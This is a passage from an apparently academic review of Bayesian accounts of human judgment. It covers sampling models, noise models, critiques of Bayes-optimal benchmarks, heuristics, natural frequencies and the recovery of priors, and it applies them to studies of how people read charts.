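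Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, answered with an experiment in which 35 people made 20 predictions about each of eight quantities. Each answer helped to set the next question, so if someone predicted that a man of 39 would live to 80, the next question about lifespans gave a random age between 0 and 80. The researchers chose this design because the two accounts imply different long-run results. A person who draws each answer at random from a Bayesian posterior will eventually give answers distributed like their prior, whereas a person who remembers only two cases will end up repeating the smaller one.

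People didn't get stuck. In the last ten rounds, all but one of the 35 still gave higher answers to higher numbers for film takings, and the pattern was similar for poems and pharaohs. Across people, the final answers were distributed much as the Bayesian model predicted. The two-case model did slightly better than the Bayesian model for poems and lifespans but clearly worse for the other four quantities the researchers could analyse.

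This rules out a fixed pair of memories. It doesn't show that individuals are ideal Bayesians, and the data give some reason to doubt that they are. On average, people's predictions for film takings rose by about 86 cents for each extra dollar in the question, whereas the ideal rule adds $1.50. Lewandowsky and colleagues also concede that the experiment can't separate a person's prior from the way they turn it into an answer, and that someone who recalls only a few cases at a time from a large store would be indistinguishable from their Bayesian reasoner. The dispute with Mozer's team is then about whether people recall the same few cases each time or fresh ones.

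### Bayesian brains that don't calculate

In *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities*, Sanborn and Chater (2016) argue that a Bayesian brain can be bad at simple probability questions because it need not represent or calculate probabilities at all. Instead, it draws samples, meaning cases that it remembers or imagines. To judge the chance of knocking a coconut off its stand at a fair, a person might recall or picture several throws and see how many succeed. The results would match exact Bayesian inference with enormous numbers of samples, but are erratic with only a handful.

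Drawing only a few samples may still be sensible. Suppose the evidence favours one of two options by 70% to 30%. A person who always picks the more probable option is right 70% of the time, and one who guesses is right 50% of the time. Someone who draws a single sample from these probabilities and goes with it is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Going with the majority of three samples raises that only to about 61%. If each sample takes time, one may be enough. Vul and colleagues (2014) developed this argument by taking into account the time spent on each sample.

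Sampling could also explain the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel end in "ing", and how many have "n" as the sixth letter. They gave a higher number for the "ing" words, even though every one of those words has "n" in sixth place. The ending "ing" is a much better cue for recalling words, so people who judge frequency by what they can recall will make this mistake even if they have no false beliefs about English.

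The philosophical paper *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* suggests that, on this account, believing something with 70% probability might mean being disposed to have it come to mind in about 70% of samples. The mind would not store the 70% as a number, so a person could not find it by introspection.

### Turning samples into a number

Counting samples doesn't fully explain what people report, because a person who pictures one throw and sees the coconut fall would have to say that success is certain. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that the mind corrects for small samples by treating them as data and combining them with a generic prior, Beta(b,b), which is symmetrical around 50% and is the same for every topic. If S of N samples are successes, the posterior is Beta(b+S, b+N−S), and the person reports its mean, (S+b)/(N+2b). With b = 1, one success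 in one throw gives an estimate of two thirds instead of 100%.

On average, a person whose underlying belief is p will draw N·p successes, so the expected report is

(N·p + b) / (N + 2b)

With ten samples and b = 1, a belief of 90% comes out as about 83%, and a belief of 10% as about 17%. Only a belief of 50% stays the same. This shift towards 50% resembles one of the oldest findings in the field, that people avoid extreme probabilities. Zhu and colleagues argue that some of it follows from applying Bayes' rule to few samples, and so may not deserve to be called a bias.

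The conjunction fallacy follows if people draw fewer samples for harder questions. Suppose someone believes that a random English day has a 10% chance of being icy and an 8% chance of being both icy and frosty. If they draw ten samples for the simple question, they report about 17% on average. Checking two conditions per sample takes longer, so suppose they draw only five for the combined question. Their average report is then (0.4 + 1)/7, or 20%, which is higher than for ice alone even though their underlying beliefs are consistent. If the chance of ice were 50%, the fallacy would seldom appear, because the difference between the two beliefs would be larger than the distortion.

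The model does not easily explain why people commit the conjunction fallacy much more often when they choose which of two descriptions is more probable than when they estimate the probability of each. Someone making a choice could easily use the same samples for both descriptions, and would then never commit the fallacy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only a summary of their samples and have to draw new ones, and that they may draw fewer for a choice than for an estimate.

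Zhu and colleagues themselves qualify the claim that this is rational. Their generic prior makes reports more accurate than raw counts would be, but applying it to every question is inconsistent. Nobody can consistently hold flat priors for "icy and frosty", "icy but not frosty" and "icy" all at once. A consistent prior would be no harder to compute and would make reports coherent on average, which people's reports are not. Zhu and colleagues think the mind may use one prior for everything because it's often unclear whether a real event counts as simple or combined.

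### A rival explanation: noise

In papers from 2014 onwards, Costello and Watts had already explained many of the same errors without any Bayesian correction. In their model, people count remembered cases but misread each one with a small probability d, counting some failures as successes and some successes as failures. The average report is then (1 − 2d)p + d. If d is 1 in 12, a belief of 90% again comes out as 83%. The two formulas are identical when d = b/(N+2b), so average estimates of single events cannot distinguish the models.

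The noise model and the Bayesian sampler differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost given that it is icy. In the noise model, people count the icy days and then the frosty ones among them, and misreadings affect both counts. In the Bayesian sampler, people imagine only icy days. The noise model predicts that certain sums of probability estimates will be zero on average. The sampler predicts that, for two closely related events, these sums will be positive when the events are rare and negative when they are common.

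Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students to make the same 40 probability estimates three times, about weather that was "icy" and "frosty" or "normal" and "typical". They combined the estimates into eight critical totals that would be zero if the answers followed probability theory. Seven differed from zero in the direction that the sampler predicted. The sampler also best described the average answers of 40 students, against 18 for the noise model and one for plain counting. In a second experiment, with 84 students and less closely related weather, the critical totals did not distinguish between the models, though the sampler still did better for 52 people.

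The evidence was less clear when the researchers looked at how individual answers varied. The sampling model fitted better if they assumed that people draw 17 samples or fewer. When they allowed more, the noise model fitted about as well, and in the second experiment it fitted better. Sundh and colleagues later compared the average of a person's repeated judgments with their variance. According to the University of Warwick's *SAMPLING* project, which includes this work, the results favour a small number of samples adjusted by a prior.

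Under the formula both models share, people report probabilities that are systematically less extreme than their beliefs. For anyone who asks users for probabilities, this matters more than the choice between the models.

### Resource rationality

If the mind uses only a few samples because drawing more would take too much time and effort, exact Bayesian inference may be the wrong standard for judging it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose resource rationality instead, which defines the best strategy as the one, among those a limited mind could carry out, with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the time and effort it takes. By this standard, barely distinguishing a survey of 158 people from one of 750,000 might be a reasonable way to save effort if nothing depends on the answer, but a mistake if a hospital's budget does.

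Nobody observes the costs, so a researcher who estimates them from the same behaviour the theory is meant to explain can make almost anything look optimal. Better tests vary the stakes or the person's experience and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which larger rewards led people to pick the better option more consistently, as they would if they drew more samples. The Warwick project also reports that, in a study of poker probabilities, more experienced players gave more accurate and more coherent answers. A model in which accuracy and coherence both improve with the number of samples predicts this, although experienced players presumably also know more about poker.

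Recent work measures the gap between people and an ideal reasoner with unlimited capacity more precisely than it explains that gap. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), people pressed four buttons that lit up red or green. One button gave red 90% of the time, and the others 50%. After between 2 and 15 presses, players had to name the odd one out. The 46 people who finished all 100 games were right about 61% of the time. A perfect Bayesian player would be right 67.8% of the time and a guesser 25%, so people achieved more than four fifths of the possible gain over guessing. The study doesn't measure how players traded accuracy against mental effort, so it can't show whether the remaining gap was a sensible saving of effort or a mistake.

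Spicer and colleagues (2026), also part of the Warwick project, studied the samples themselves. They asked people to generate possible outcomes of risky choices and found that the participants' sampling was biased, with each outcome depending on the one before. This fits *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023), which had extended the earlier model to interval estimates and response times by assuming that what comes to mind next depends on what has just come to mind. Samples that depend on each other in this way are less informative than the same number of independent ones.

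### What a stated prior would then be

Most of these experiments concern the probability of an event or a single best guess, and none of them tests a chart interface. But if sampling is roughly right, the prior a user enters on a screen depends on whatever came to mind at that moment. Suppose someone's underlying belief in a claim is 30%, and they draw ten independent samples and correct them with b = 1. About seven times in ten, they will report 25%, 33% or 42%, and otherwise a number further from 30%. They could report 25% on Monday and 42% on Tuesday without any change in their belief.

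This could be why Karduni and colleagues got such weakly related answers when they asked for the same beliefs in two ways. Asking the same question repeatedly would help to check this, because a sampler's answers should centre on a stable value. A designer could also average several answers from the same user to estimate the prior better, but the gain will be smaller than it looks if users remember their first answer or keep thinking of the same cases.

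Averaging doesn't remove the pull towards 50%, which can distort a prior's width as well as its position. Suppose a user answering the interval questions from Kim and colleagues' first study guesses 20% and is actually 90% sure that the figure is between 15% and 25%. That belief is equivalent to a sample of roughly 170 people. If the user reports 83% instead, the fitted prior is equivalent to a sample of only about 120. The normative posterior will then give the user's earlier belief too little weight, so a user who updates perfectly from their actual belief will appear to update too little.

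## The case against Bayes-optimal behaviour as a benchmark

Anyone who says a chart reader updated too little assumes there is a correct amount of updating. Researchers usually take that amount from a Bayesian benchmark, the answer an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give to the same problem.

Few critics of the Bayesian benchmark object to Bayes' rule as mathematics. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis accept that Bayesian methods are the best way to work out the probability of an event, and they use one to calculate a patient's chance of having cancer. They doubt that we can learn much about minds from the same calculation. They note that some modellers use the benchmark only to measure how well people perform, without claiming anything about how people think. Others claim that the mind itself carries out something like Bayesian inference,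 which needs much stronger evidence. Chart researchers mostly use the benchmark to measure performance, but Bowers and Davis think modellers have too much freedom for either use to work well.

### Choosing assumptions to fit the behaviour

To build a benchmark, a researcher must choose a prior, a likelihood, a goal for the person and a rule for turning the posterior into an answer. If the researcher can choose these after seeing what people did, almost any behaviour can count as optimal.

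Bowers and Davis illustrate this with the perception of speed. Objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low. In 2002 Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained the illusion by assuming that the visual system expects most things to move slowly and relies more on this expectation when the image is poor. They conceded that they had no direct evidence for such a prior. Other researchers then found that people often overestimate the speed of fast objects at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli responded that a prior rising at high speeds would fit that result too.

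Researchers can just as easily adjust the aims they assume people have. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, yet they nearly always jump early. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie (2009) suggested that goalkeepers are trying to minimise regret as well as goals conceded, because conceding feels worse to a keeper who stood still. That is plausible, but if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too.

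The psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love made a related complaint in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They object to explaining behaviour from rational principles without any account of mental processes, and compare this approach with behaviourism, which also set mechanisms aside. *Post hoc rationalism in science*, a commentary on their article, extends the criticism to anyone, Bayesian or not, who calls judgments rational after seeing the data.

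The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2013) tested how much the assumptions matter by re-examining Griffiths and Tenenbaum's finding that students' guesses about films, poems and lifespans match the Bayesian predictions. In the poem question, a friend reads out her favourite line and says it is, for example, line 5. The original model assumed that a favourite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in the poem. Marcus and Davis checked this against a collection of favourite passages from the Academy of American Poets, where most came from the beginning or the end of a poem. They then rebuilt the model with the positions found there. *Supplement to “How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?”* gives both models' predictions for the number of lines still to come.

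| Line quoted | Students' average guess | Model with all lines equally likely | Model with real favourite passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 32 | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| 67 | 28 | 19 | 2 |

Both models are Bayesian, but the students did fairly well when judged by the first and badly on every line after the opening few when judged by the second. The second model uses more facts, although its predictions for later lines rest on only 50 passages. A student might also suspect that the experimenter had picked the line number arbitrarily, in which case the first model makes more sense. Films raise the same difficulty, since they earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million of its $533 million in three days. If a film is picked at random from those now showing, its total is probably not much higher than what it has already earned,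 so multiplying by 1.5, as the original model did, would give too high an answer.

The rule for turning beliefs into answers can matter even more. In an experiment by Frank and Goodman (2012), people saw a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. They were told that a speaker had used the word "blue" to pick out one of them, and they divided $100 in bets between the three. The researchers took priors from a separate group, which gave 20% for the blue square and 40% for each of the other shapes. They modelled speakers as choosing words in proportion to how specific the words are. "Circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two, so a speaker who means the blue circle says "blue" a third of the time. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time, because "square" also fits two objects. Bayes' rule weighs 0.5 × 0.2 for the blue square against 0.33 × 0.4 for the blue circle,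 which gives 43% and 57%. People's bets were close to that split.

Marcus and Davis replaced this rule with the one decision theory recommends, under which a speaker always uses the most specific word. Nobody would then call the circle "blue", so a listener should bet all $100 on the square. This more rational rule fits the data far worse. The original model's prediction also depends on which words it includes, and adding "round" changes the split to 55% for the square and 45% for the circle.

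Marcus and Davis also suspect that researchers report the tasks on which people do well. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum explained how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall by assuming that they know Newtonian physics but see the positions of the blocks imprecisely. When Marcus and Davis applied this model to balance beams, it predicted that people would answer correctly unless the beam was nearly level or their perception was implausibly poor. But children and many adults often make mistakes, such as comparing the weights and ignoring their distance from the middle.

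Bayesian modellers have replied to each set of critics. Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, deny that anyone holds the view Jones and Love attack, and say that their field already studies mental processes and compares rival models rigorously. Jones and Love (2011), in *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, are unpersuaded and point out that some of their opponents say both that all Bayesian models are grounded in mechanisms and that nobody should judge the models on mechanisms.

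Griffiths and colleagues complain that Bowers and Davis never tested the Bayesian framework against specific alternatives, which is largely fair. Bowers and Davis do suggest an alternative for lifespans, in which students know that people live to about 75, ignore any age well below that and add a few years to any age above it. But they didn't fit this rule to the data. In their rejoinder, Bowers and Davis (2012) argue that a Bayesian analysis cannot begin unless the researcher assumes that people are close to optimal.

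Michael Frank, who built the word model with Noah Goodman, answered Marcus and Davis in a blog post, *Response to Marcus & Davis (2013)* (2014). He and his colleagues had used the proportional rule in 2009, before they ran this experiment, and they had fitted no numerical parameters to the data. When they and another group repeated the study, the results were very similar. This is a good defence against the charge of tinkering, and Marcus and Davis conceded that this line of research had been consistent. Goodman, Frank and colleagues then replied formally in *Relevant and Robust* (2015). Marcus and Davis responded in *Still searching for principles* that other Bayesian models use different rules, such as picking the most probable answer or reporting the median, and that no general principle determines which one applies. They also counted the possible models of one experiment, in which infants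 decide whether a yellow ball will squeak, and found more than 7,500, all about equally well motivated.

Goodman's team wrote that "an optimal analysis is not *the* optimal analysis", which Marcus and Davis quote as a way of dodging the problem. The statement seems reasonable for cognitive science, since a modeller can work out what follows from one set of assumptions and then try another. It is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants a benchmark. A score measures distance from one answer, so if several answers are defensible, someone has to choose among them.

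Kim and colleagues have less freedom than these modellers, because they ask each person for a prior and know how many people the chart covers, but they still have to decide how much a sensible reader would trust the data. A researcher could make that choice before seeing anyone's answers, as Bowers and Davis recommend, and report how the scores change under other reasonable choices.

### Dropping the claim of optimality

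Some researchers think the argument about optimality is a distraction. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison, in *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018), reviewed extensive evidence that people fall short of the ideal even in simple visual tasks. For example, if a faint target appears in three trials out of four, an ideal observer would report seeing it on weaker evidence than if it appeared in half of them. People lower their threshold too, but usually by too little, much as Phillips and Edwards's participants revised their probabilities too little.

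Rahnev and Denison argue that calling perception "optimal" or "suboptimal" explains very little. Someone who sets the wrong threshold for reporting a target may have misjudged how often the target appears or how noisy their own vision is, may care more about one kind of mistake than another, or may have a poor rule for deciding. Rahnev and Denison want researchers to work out which of these is true and to build models that predict people's behaviour, including their mistakes, across many tasks.

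Tauber, Navarro and colleagues make a similar proposal but keep the Bayesian mathematics. In their descriptive models, researchers use people's answers to estimate their priors and the weight they give to the data. One model allows for the possibility that people discount part of the evidence, and it measures how much they discount without implying that they should use all of it. Perceived sample size can work in the same way. "This reader updated as though the chart had shown 38 residents" describes the reader, and it becomes a criticism only if we add that the reader should have counted all 158.

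Frank (2013) notes that Bayesian modellers' attitudes to optimality vary a good deal, and that many have become more cautious about it as the field has paid more attention to mental processes. But *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on misinformation and human judgment, still describes the ideal observer as an "upper-bound benchmark" on human behaviour.

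Rahnev and Denison's advice suits scientists explaining perception better than designers choosing between two charts. In Kim's team's third study, the typical reader of the small survey judged its sample size almost correctly when the chart was animated but not when it was static. A descriptive model would give only the two perceived sizes. To call the animation better, a designer needs a target, which here was the true sample size. The target needn't be Bayesian, and a designer could instead ask which group made more accurate predictions or better decisions.

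### When the calculation is too large

Suppose a doctor is considering 30 conditions, and a patient may have any combination of them. An ideal reasoner would need a probability for each of the 2³⁰ combinations, just over a billion. Ten more conditions would multiply that number by about a thousand. The doctor can avoid most of this work if the conditions are unrelated and cause different symptoms, because each can then be assessed separately. But in 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard when the connections among conditions and symptoms can take any form. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve all such problems in a time that grows only as a fixed power of their size.

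The usual response to the intractability of exact Bayesian inference is that the mind approximates it. In *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argue that this isn't enough, because finding an answer guaranteed to be close is also intractable in general. This is a problem for Sanborn and Chater's sampling theories, because in the hardest problems a good approximation could take more samples than any brain could draw in a lifetime.

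These proofs concern the worst cases, which people may rarely meet. Kwisthout and colleagues recommend looking for features that make everyday problems easy, such as few connections between the unknowns. A Bayesian can accept this, but then has to say which problems the theory covers and check that people do worse on the others.

This difficulty doesn't arise in Kim's dementia example, where the arithmetic takes two additions, but it returns if researchers try to make the benchmark fairer. A thoughtful reader might wonder whether this chain's residents resemble residents elsewhere, whether the company had a reason to undercount, and whether other charts from the same source share this one's faults. Each doubt adds an unknown that may depend on the others. The simple benchmark leaves these unknowns out, while a complete one might be too large for the researcher to compute, and it would be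 odd to mark a reader down for missing an answer that nobody could compute.

### When ignoring data predicts better

Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd, Ralph Hertwig and others have a more radical objection. They judge a way of thinking by how well it suits the environment where people use it, an approach called ecological rationality. On their view, a simpler rule that ignores some information can be more accurate, not just easier to use.

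Their best-known example is a rule named take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person checks clues, such as whether each city is a capital or has a major football team, starting with the most reliable. The person decides by the first clue that distinguishes the cities and ignores the rest. In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues, on 20 sets of real data. Regression was slightly more accurate on the data used to fit it, with 77% correct against 75%, but take-the-best was more accurate on new data, with 71% against 68%.

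To see how this can happen, imagine drawing many samples and making an estimate from each. The bias is the gap between the average estimate and the truth. The variance measures how much the estimates scatter around their own average. Together they determine the expected squared error:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the average dementia rate across all assisted-living centres is 42%, and we want to estimate the rate at one centre where it is really 30%. We could check the records of a few residents there and report the proportion with dementia. This method has no bias, and its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 / n, where n is the number of records. With five records the variance is 0.042, so the typical error is about 20 percentage points. We could instead ignore the records and always answer 42%. This method has no variance and a bias of 12 points, so it is always wrong by 12 points.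 Ignoring the records has a smaller typical error until we have 15 of them.

A Bayesian would reply that nobody should have reported the raw proportion. If centres typically differ from the 42% average by about 12 points, the Beta distribution with that mean and spread carries as much weight as records from about 16 imagined residents. A Bayesian with this prior pools these with the real records, which pulls ("shrinks") the estimate towards 42%.

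| Records checked | Typical error, raw proportion | Typical error, always 42% | Typical error, Bayesian with this prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.5 points | 12.0 points | 10.4 points |
| 50 | 6.5 points | 12.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 12.0 points | 2.0 points |

The Bayesian estimate has some bias and some variance, but with 5 or 50 records its total error is lower than that of either rival. In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) proved that take-the-best is what Bayesian inference becomes when the prior is infinitely strong, and that ordinary regression is at the opposite end of the scale. Jones and Love had earlier criticised Bayesian Fundamentalism. In all the paper's simulations, a prior of intermediate strength did better than either extreme, so giving information less weight was better than ignoring it.

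But the last column of the table depends on a prior that matches how centres really vary. The confident user holds Beta(20,180), equivalent to 200 imagined residents with a rate of 10%. After 50 records, that user's Bayesian estimate would typically be wrong by about 16 points, which is worse than both the raw proportion and the fixed answer of 42%. Gigerenzer's school emphasises this dependence. They distinguish small worlds, such as card games, where we can know all the probabilities, from large worlds, where we can't, and they expect simple rules to do best in the large ones.

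This matters for the chart benchmark, which depends on the priors that users state. In the study by Koonchanok and colleagues, those priors made a simulated Bayesian less accurate overall. A reader who set aside an unreliable first guess would therefore often have been right to do so, despite scoring poorly on the benchmark.

Bogdan (2026) tries to reconcile the two sides in *Free Energy Heuristics*. A standard Bayesian expects to do at least as well with more evidence if gathering and using it takes no time, effort or money. Bogdan proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that doesn't know how far to trust its own beliefs should stop after a few strong clues. Under stricter conditions, it makes the same choices as take-the-best. The proof assumes that the agent is minimising a quantity that includes a penalty for becoming too committed to one view of its own reliability. That penalty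 doesn't apply to someone who cares only about being right, so the result doesn't show that extra clues make such a person less accurate.

Bogdan's experiment compared short and long chains of written reasoning in seven language models, over 7,875 responses. On questions with no settled answer, such as one-off forecasts and open-ended dilemmas, longer reasoning cut accuracy by about 17 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 26). There was no such loss on questions with definite answers. The drop was clearest in the mid-sized and larger models, weaker in the two most advanced, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. This is evidence that more reasoning can make a language model less accurate on some questions, but we can infer little from it about people reading charts, who differ from these models in how they take in evidence and when they stop.

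### Frequency formats and the return of Bayes' rule

The best-known design advice from Gigerenzer's school is to present probabilities as counts. Bowers and Davis describe a blood test for a cancer that affects 0.5% of people. The test detects 99.5% of cases but also gives a positive result for 1% of healthy people. By Bayes' rule, a person who tests positive has only a 33% chance of having the cancer. Doctors often get such problems wrong. Steurer and colleagues (2002) found that only 22% of general practitioners could correctly combine a test's accuracy with the rarity of a disease, and David Eddy reported in 1982 that 95 out of 100 doctors apparently ignored the rarity.

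The same facts are easier to use when stated as counts, which researchers call natural frequencies. Out of 1,000 people, 5 have the cancer, and all 5 will probably test positive. Of the 995 who don't have it, about 10 will also test positive. So 5 of the 15 people who test positive, or one in three, have the cancer.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested this idea in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995). They gave 60 students 15 problems, including one about breast cancer screening. The students reasoned in a Bayesian way in 16% of cases when they saw percentages and in 46% when they saw natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined 226 estimates of performance from 35 articles and found an average of about 4% correct for probabilities and 24% for natural frequencies, so most answers were still wrong even in the better format. Visual aids helped with both formats,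 as did shorter problems that gave the relevant totals directly, such as the 5 people with cancer and the 15 positive tests.

Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that human minds adapted to learning from cases encountered one at a time, long before anyone used percentages. Others think counts make it easier to see that the 5 people with cancer are a subset of the 15 who test positive.

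On either explanation, the studies count an answer as correct when it agrees with Bayes' rule. Gigerenzer can consistently accept this, because the problem states every relevant number and so describes a small world. He objects to applying the same standard where the numbers are missing. A chart study falls somewhere in between, because the chart supplies the data but readers have to supply their own prior. The medical problem supplies both the data and the prior, which is how common the disease is, so everyone who reads it should reach the same answer.

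## Whether people hold a prior before they are asked

A chart study asks readers for their prior, and the Bayesian benchmark makes sense only if they already had a belief to report. Suppose a researcher asks someone what share of residents in assisted-living centres have dementia, and the person answers "about 15%, probably between 10% and 20%". The person may have expected that all along. They may have had only a loose idea that the share is well under half, and chosen 15% because the form required a number. Or they may never have thought about it, and made an estimate on the spot from a grandmother's care home and a newspaper story.

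A single prior distribution describes the belief accurately only if the person already expected about 15%. If they had a loose idea, a range of distributions would describe it better. If they worked the answer out on the spot, a different question might have produced a different prior. A researcher who then says the person updated too little is judging them against a number they had no particular reason to defend.

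### Why behaviour alone can't decide it

Suppose someone sees evidence for a claim and then thinks the claim is 80% likely to be true. Those are odds of 4 to 1, and any prior odds and likelihood ratio whose product is 4 fit this judgment equally well.

| Prior | Likelihood ratio | Posterior | Posterior after a second, equally strong piece of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (1 to 1) | 4 | 80% | 94% |
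| 20% (1 to 4) | 16 | 80% | 98% |
| Two thirds (2 to 1) | 2 | 80% | 89% |

A researcher who knows the likelihood ratio can divide a person's posterior odds by it to get their prior odds. But the person may use a different ratio, and someone who half distrusts the source will use a smaller one than the researcher intended. The last column suggests a way around this problem, since the three people would give different answers after more evidence. But the researcher still has to assume that the person applies Bayes' rule both times. Someone with a prior of 50% who got a little bored and discounted the second piece of evidence could also answer 89%.

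People's choices reveal even less about their beliefs than the probabilities they state. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), which compares people with ChatGPT, uses experiments in which someone sees a few balls and says which of two cages they came from. The best choice depends only on which cage is more probable. Someone who gives that cage a probability of 60% and someone who gives it 95% make the same choice, so a continuum of non-Bayesian beliefs is consistent with perfect choices. Random mistakes give a little more information, because people make them more often when they are less sure. But a careful person who gives the evidence too little weight can look like a Bayesian who chooses carelessly.

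Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would single out one set of values for its parts. Research on perception has worked out in some detail when Bayesian models are. The simplest trouble arises when someone estimates a quantity from a blurred view of it. If their prior is a bell curve with standard deviation σ₀ and their view has an error of σ, their best estimate gives what they see a weight of

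σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²)

and the prior the rest. Doubling both σ₀ and σ leaves the weight unchanged, so a vague prior with poor eyesight produces the same average answers as a sharp prior with good eyesight. The scatter of the answers gives a further clue, but an unsteady hand adds to that scatter too. Straub and colleagues ran into this problem in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024). They recovered the prior much more accurately in simulations when they fixed σ at its true value, as a researcher could do by measuring eyesight separately.

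Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, give the most general results so far. Their model has three parts: the precision with which the senses register each value, the prior, and the loss function, which is the cost the observer attaches to errors of different sizes. They prove that if the noise in the senses is small and the same on every trial, a researcher can recover the precision. The researcher can also recover the prior, but only by knowing the loss function. Otherwise a change in one can make up for a change in the other:

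prior₂(θ) ∝ prior₁(θ) × J(θ)^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

Here J is the Fisher information, roughly one divided by the variance of the observer's error, and p is the power of the error that the observer minimises. Suppose the eye's errors are half as large for vertical lines as for diagonal ones, so J is four times as large. An observer who thinks all angles equally likely and minimises squared error (p = 2) will then answer like one who thinks vertical lines twice as likely as diagonal ones and minimises the fourth power of the error (p = 4).

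The remedy is to vary the noise, for example by flashing a picture for different lengths of time. In theory, two noise levels are enough for almost every model, even if the experimenter doesn't know how large they are. In simulations, going from one level to four helped more than doubling the number of trials. Hahn and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people reproduced the angle of a pattern that appeared for between 20 milliseconds and one second. With 2,000 trials at one duration, they could hardly tell the loss functions apart. With all five durations and nearly 10,000 trials, the best-fitting model had a flat prior and a steep penalty for large errors.

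Participants probably learned that flat prior during the session, so it is poor evidence of what they believed beforehand. In everyday scenes, vertical and horizontal edges are more common than diagonal ones, but in the experiment all angles were equally common, and the participants' prior matched the experiment.

The proofs cover judgments on a single continuous scale and assume that the person is Bayesian. They also exclude some cases, including a popular model of how people judge durations, in which errors grow in proportion to the duration and the prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Under this model, testing people at more noise levels cannot separate the prior from the loss function. Hahn and colleagues suggest teaching people a new prior first, which worked in simulation.

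A chart researcher could apply the same idea by showing each reader samples of several sizes, but the gain might be small. Sampling error is noise in the data, and Hahn and colleagues found that varying this kind of noise helps less than varying noise in perception. The readers in Kim's 2019 studies also hardly responded to sample size.

People may not represent a prior even when researchers can recover one well. *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (Xue and Rahnev, 2026) gives the example of someone judging whether a briefly flashed image belongs to category A or B. One model computes a posterior from a prior and a likelihood, while another compares the strength of the evidence with a threshold. If A becomes more common, a person can lower the threshold for answering A without representing any probability, so the two models may predict identical answers. To separate them, Xue and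 Rahnev propose crossing four priors with four reward schemes and four levels of contrast, giving 64 conditions. Early evidence from people's reported confidence in such judgments favours models that don't apply Bayes' rule.

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, tested whether people keep track of a prior and a cost or merely learn good responses by trial and error. They switched people between two combinations of prior and cost that call for the same responses, so only someone who keeps track of the prior and the cost would have anything to relearn. People behaved as though they kept track of both when they reproduced time intervals, but not when they corrected their movements for a rotated view.

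### Recovering a prior from a chain of answers

If people hold a prior before they are asked, researchers should be able to recover it without asking them to describe a distribution. Lewandowsky and colleagues did this with iterated learning, a method in which each answer helps set the next question. When people guessed a poem's length from a line number, the computer picked the next line number at random between 1 and the length they had just guessed.

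The method relies on a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish that if each answer is a random draw from the person's posterior, the distribution of answers converges to their prior, whatever the opening question was. Suppose someone believes that every poem has either 10 or 20 lines and that 75% have 10. A line number of 10 or less is twice as probable if the poem has 10 lines, so it raises the odds of a 10-line poem from 3 to 1 to 6 to 1, and the person answers "10" six times in seven. After an answer of "10", the next line number is always 10 or less, so the person switches to "20" one time in seven. After an answer of "20", the next line number is above 10 half the time, which forces another "20", so the person switches to "10" three times in seven. Switches in the two directions balance when 75% of the answers are "10", which matches the prior.

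In the long run, switches in the two directions balance. This happens when "10" is three times as common as "20", because 3 × 1/7 equals 1 × 3/7, and that three-to-one ratio is the prior. The chain approaches this ratio quickly, and someone who starts with "20" has a 74% chance of answering "10" five rounds later.

In the experiment, the opening number stopped making a detectable difference within four rounds. The Bayesian model, using the real distribution of each quantity and no adjustable parameters, accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in the final distributions. The computer mixed questions about different quantities together, and the answers for each settled on a different distribution, whereas tiredness or a general habit of answering would have pushed them all in the same direction. People received no feedback, so they must have brought the knowledge with them. For familiar quantities,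 this is good evidence that people hold something like a prior before anyone asks.

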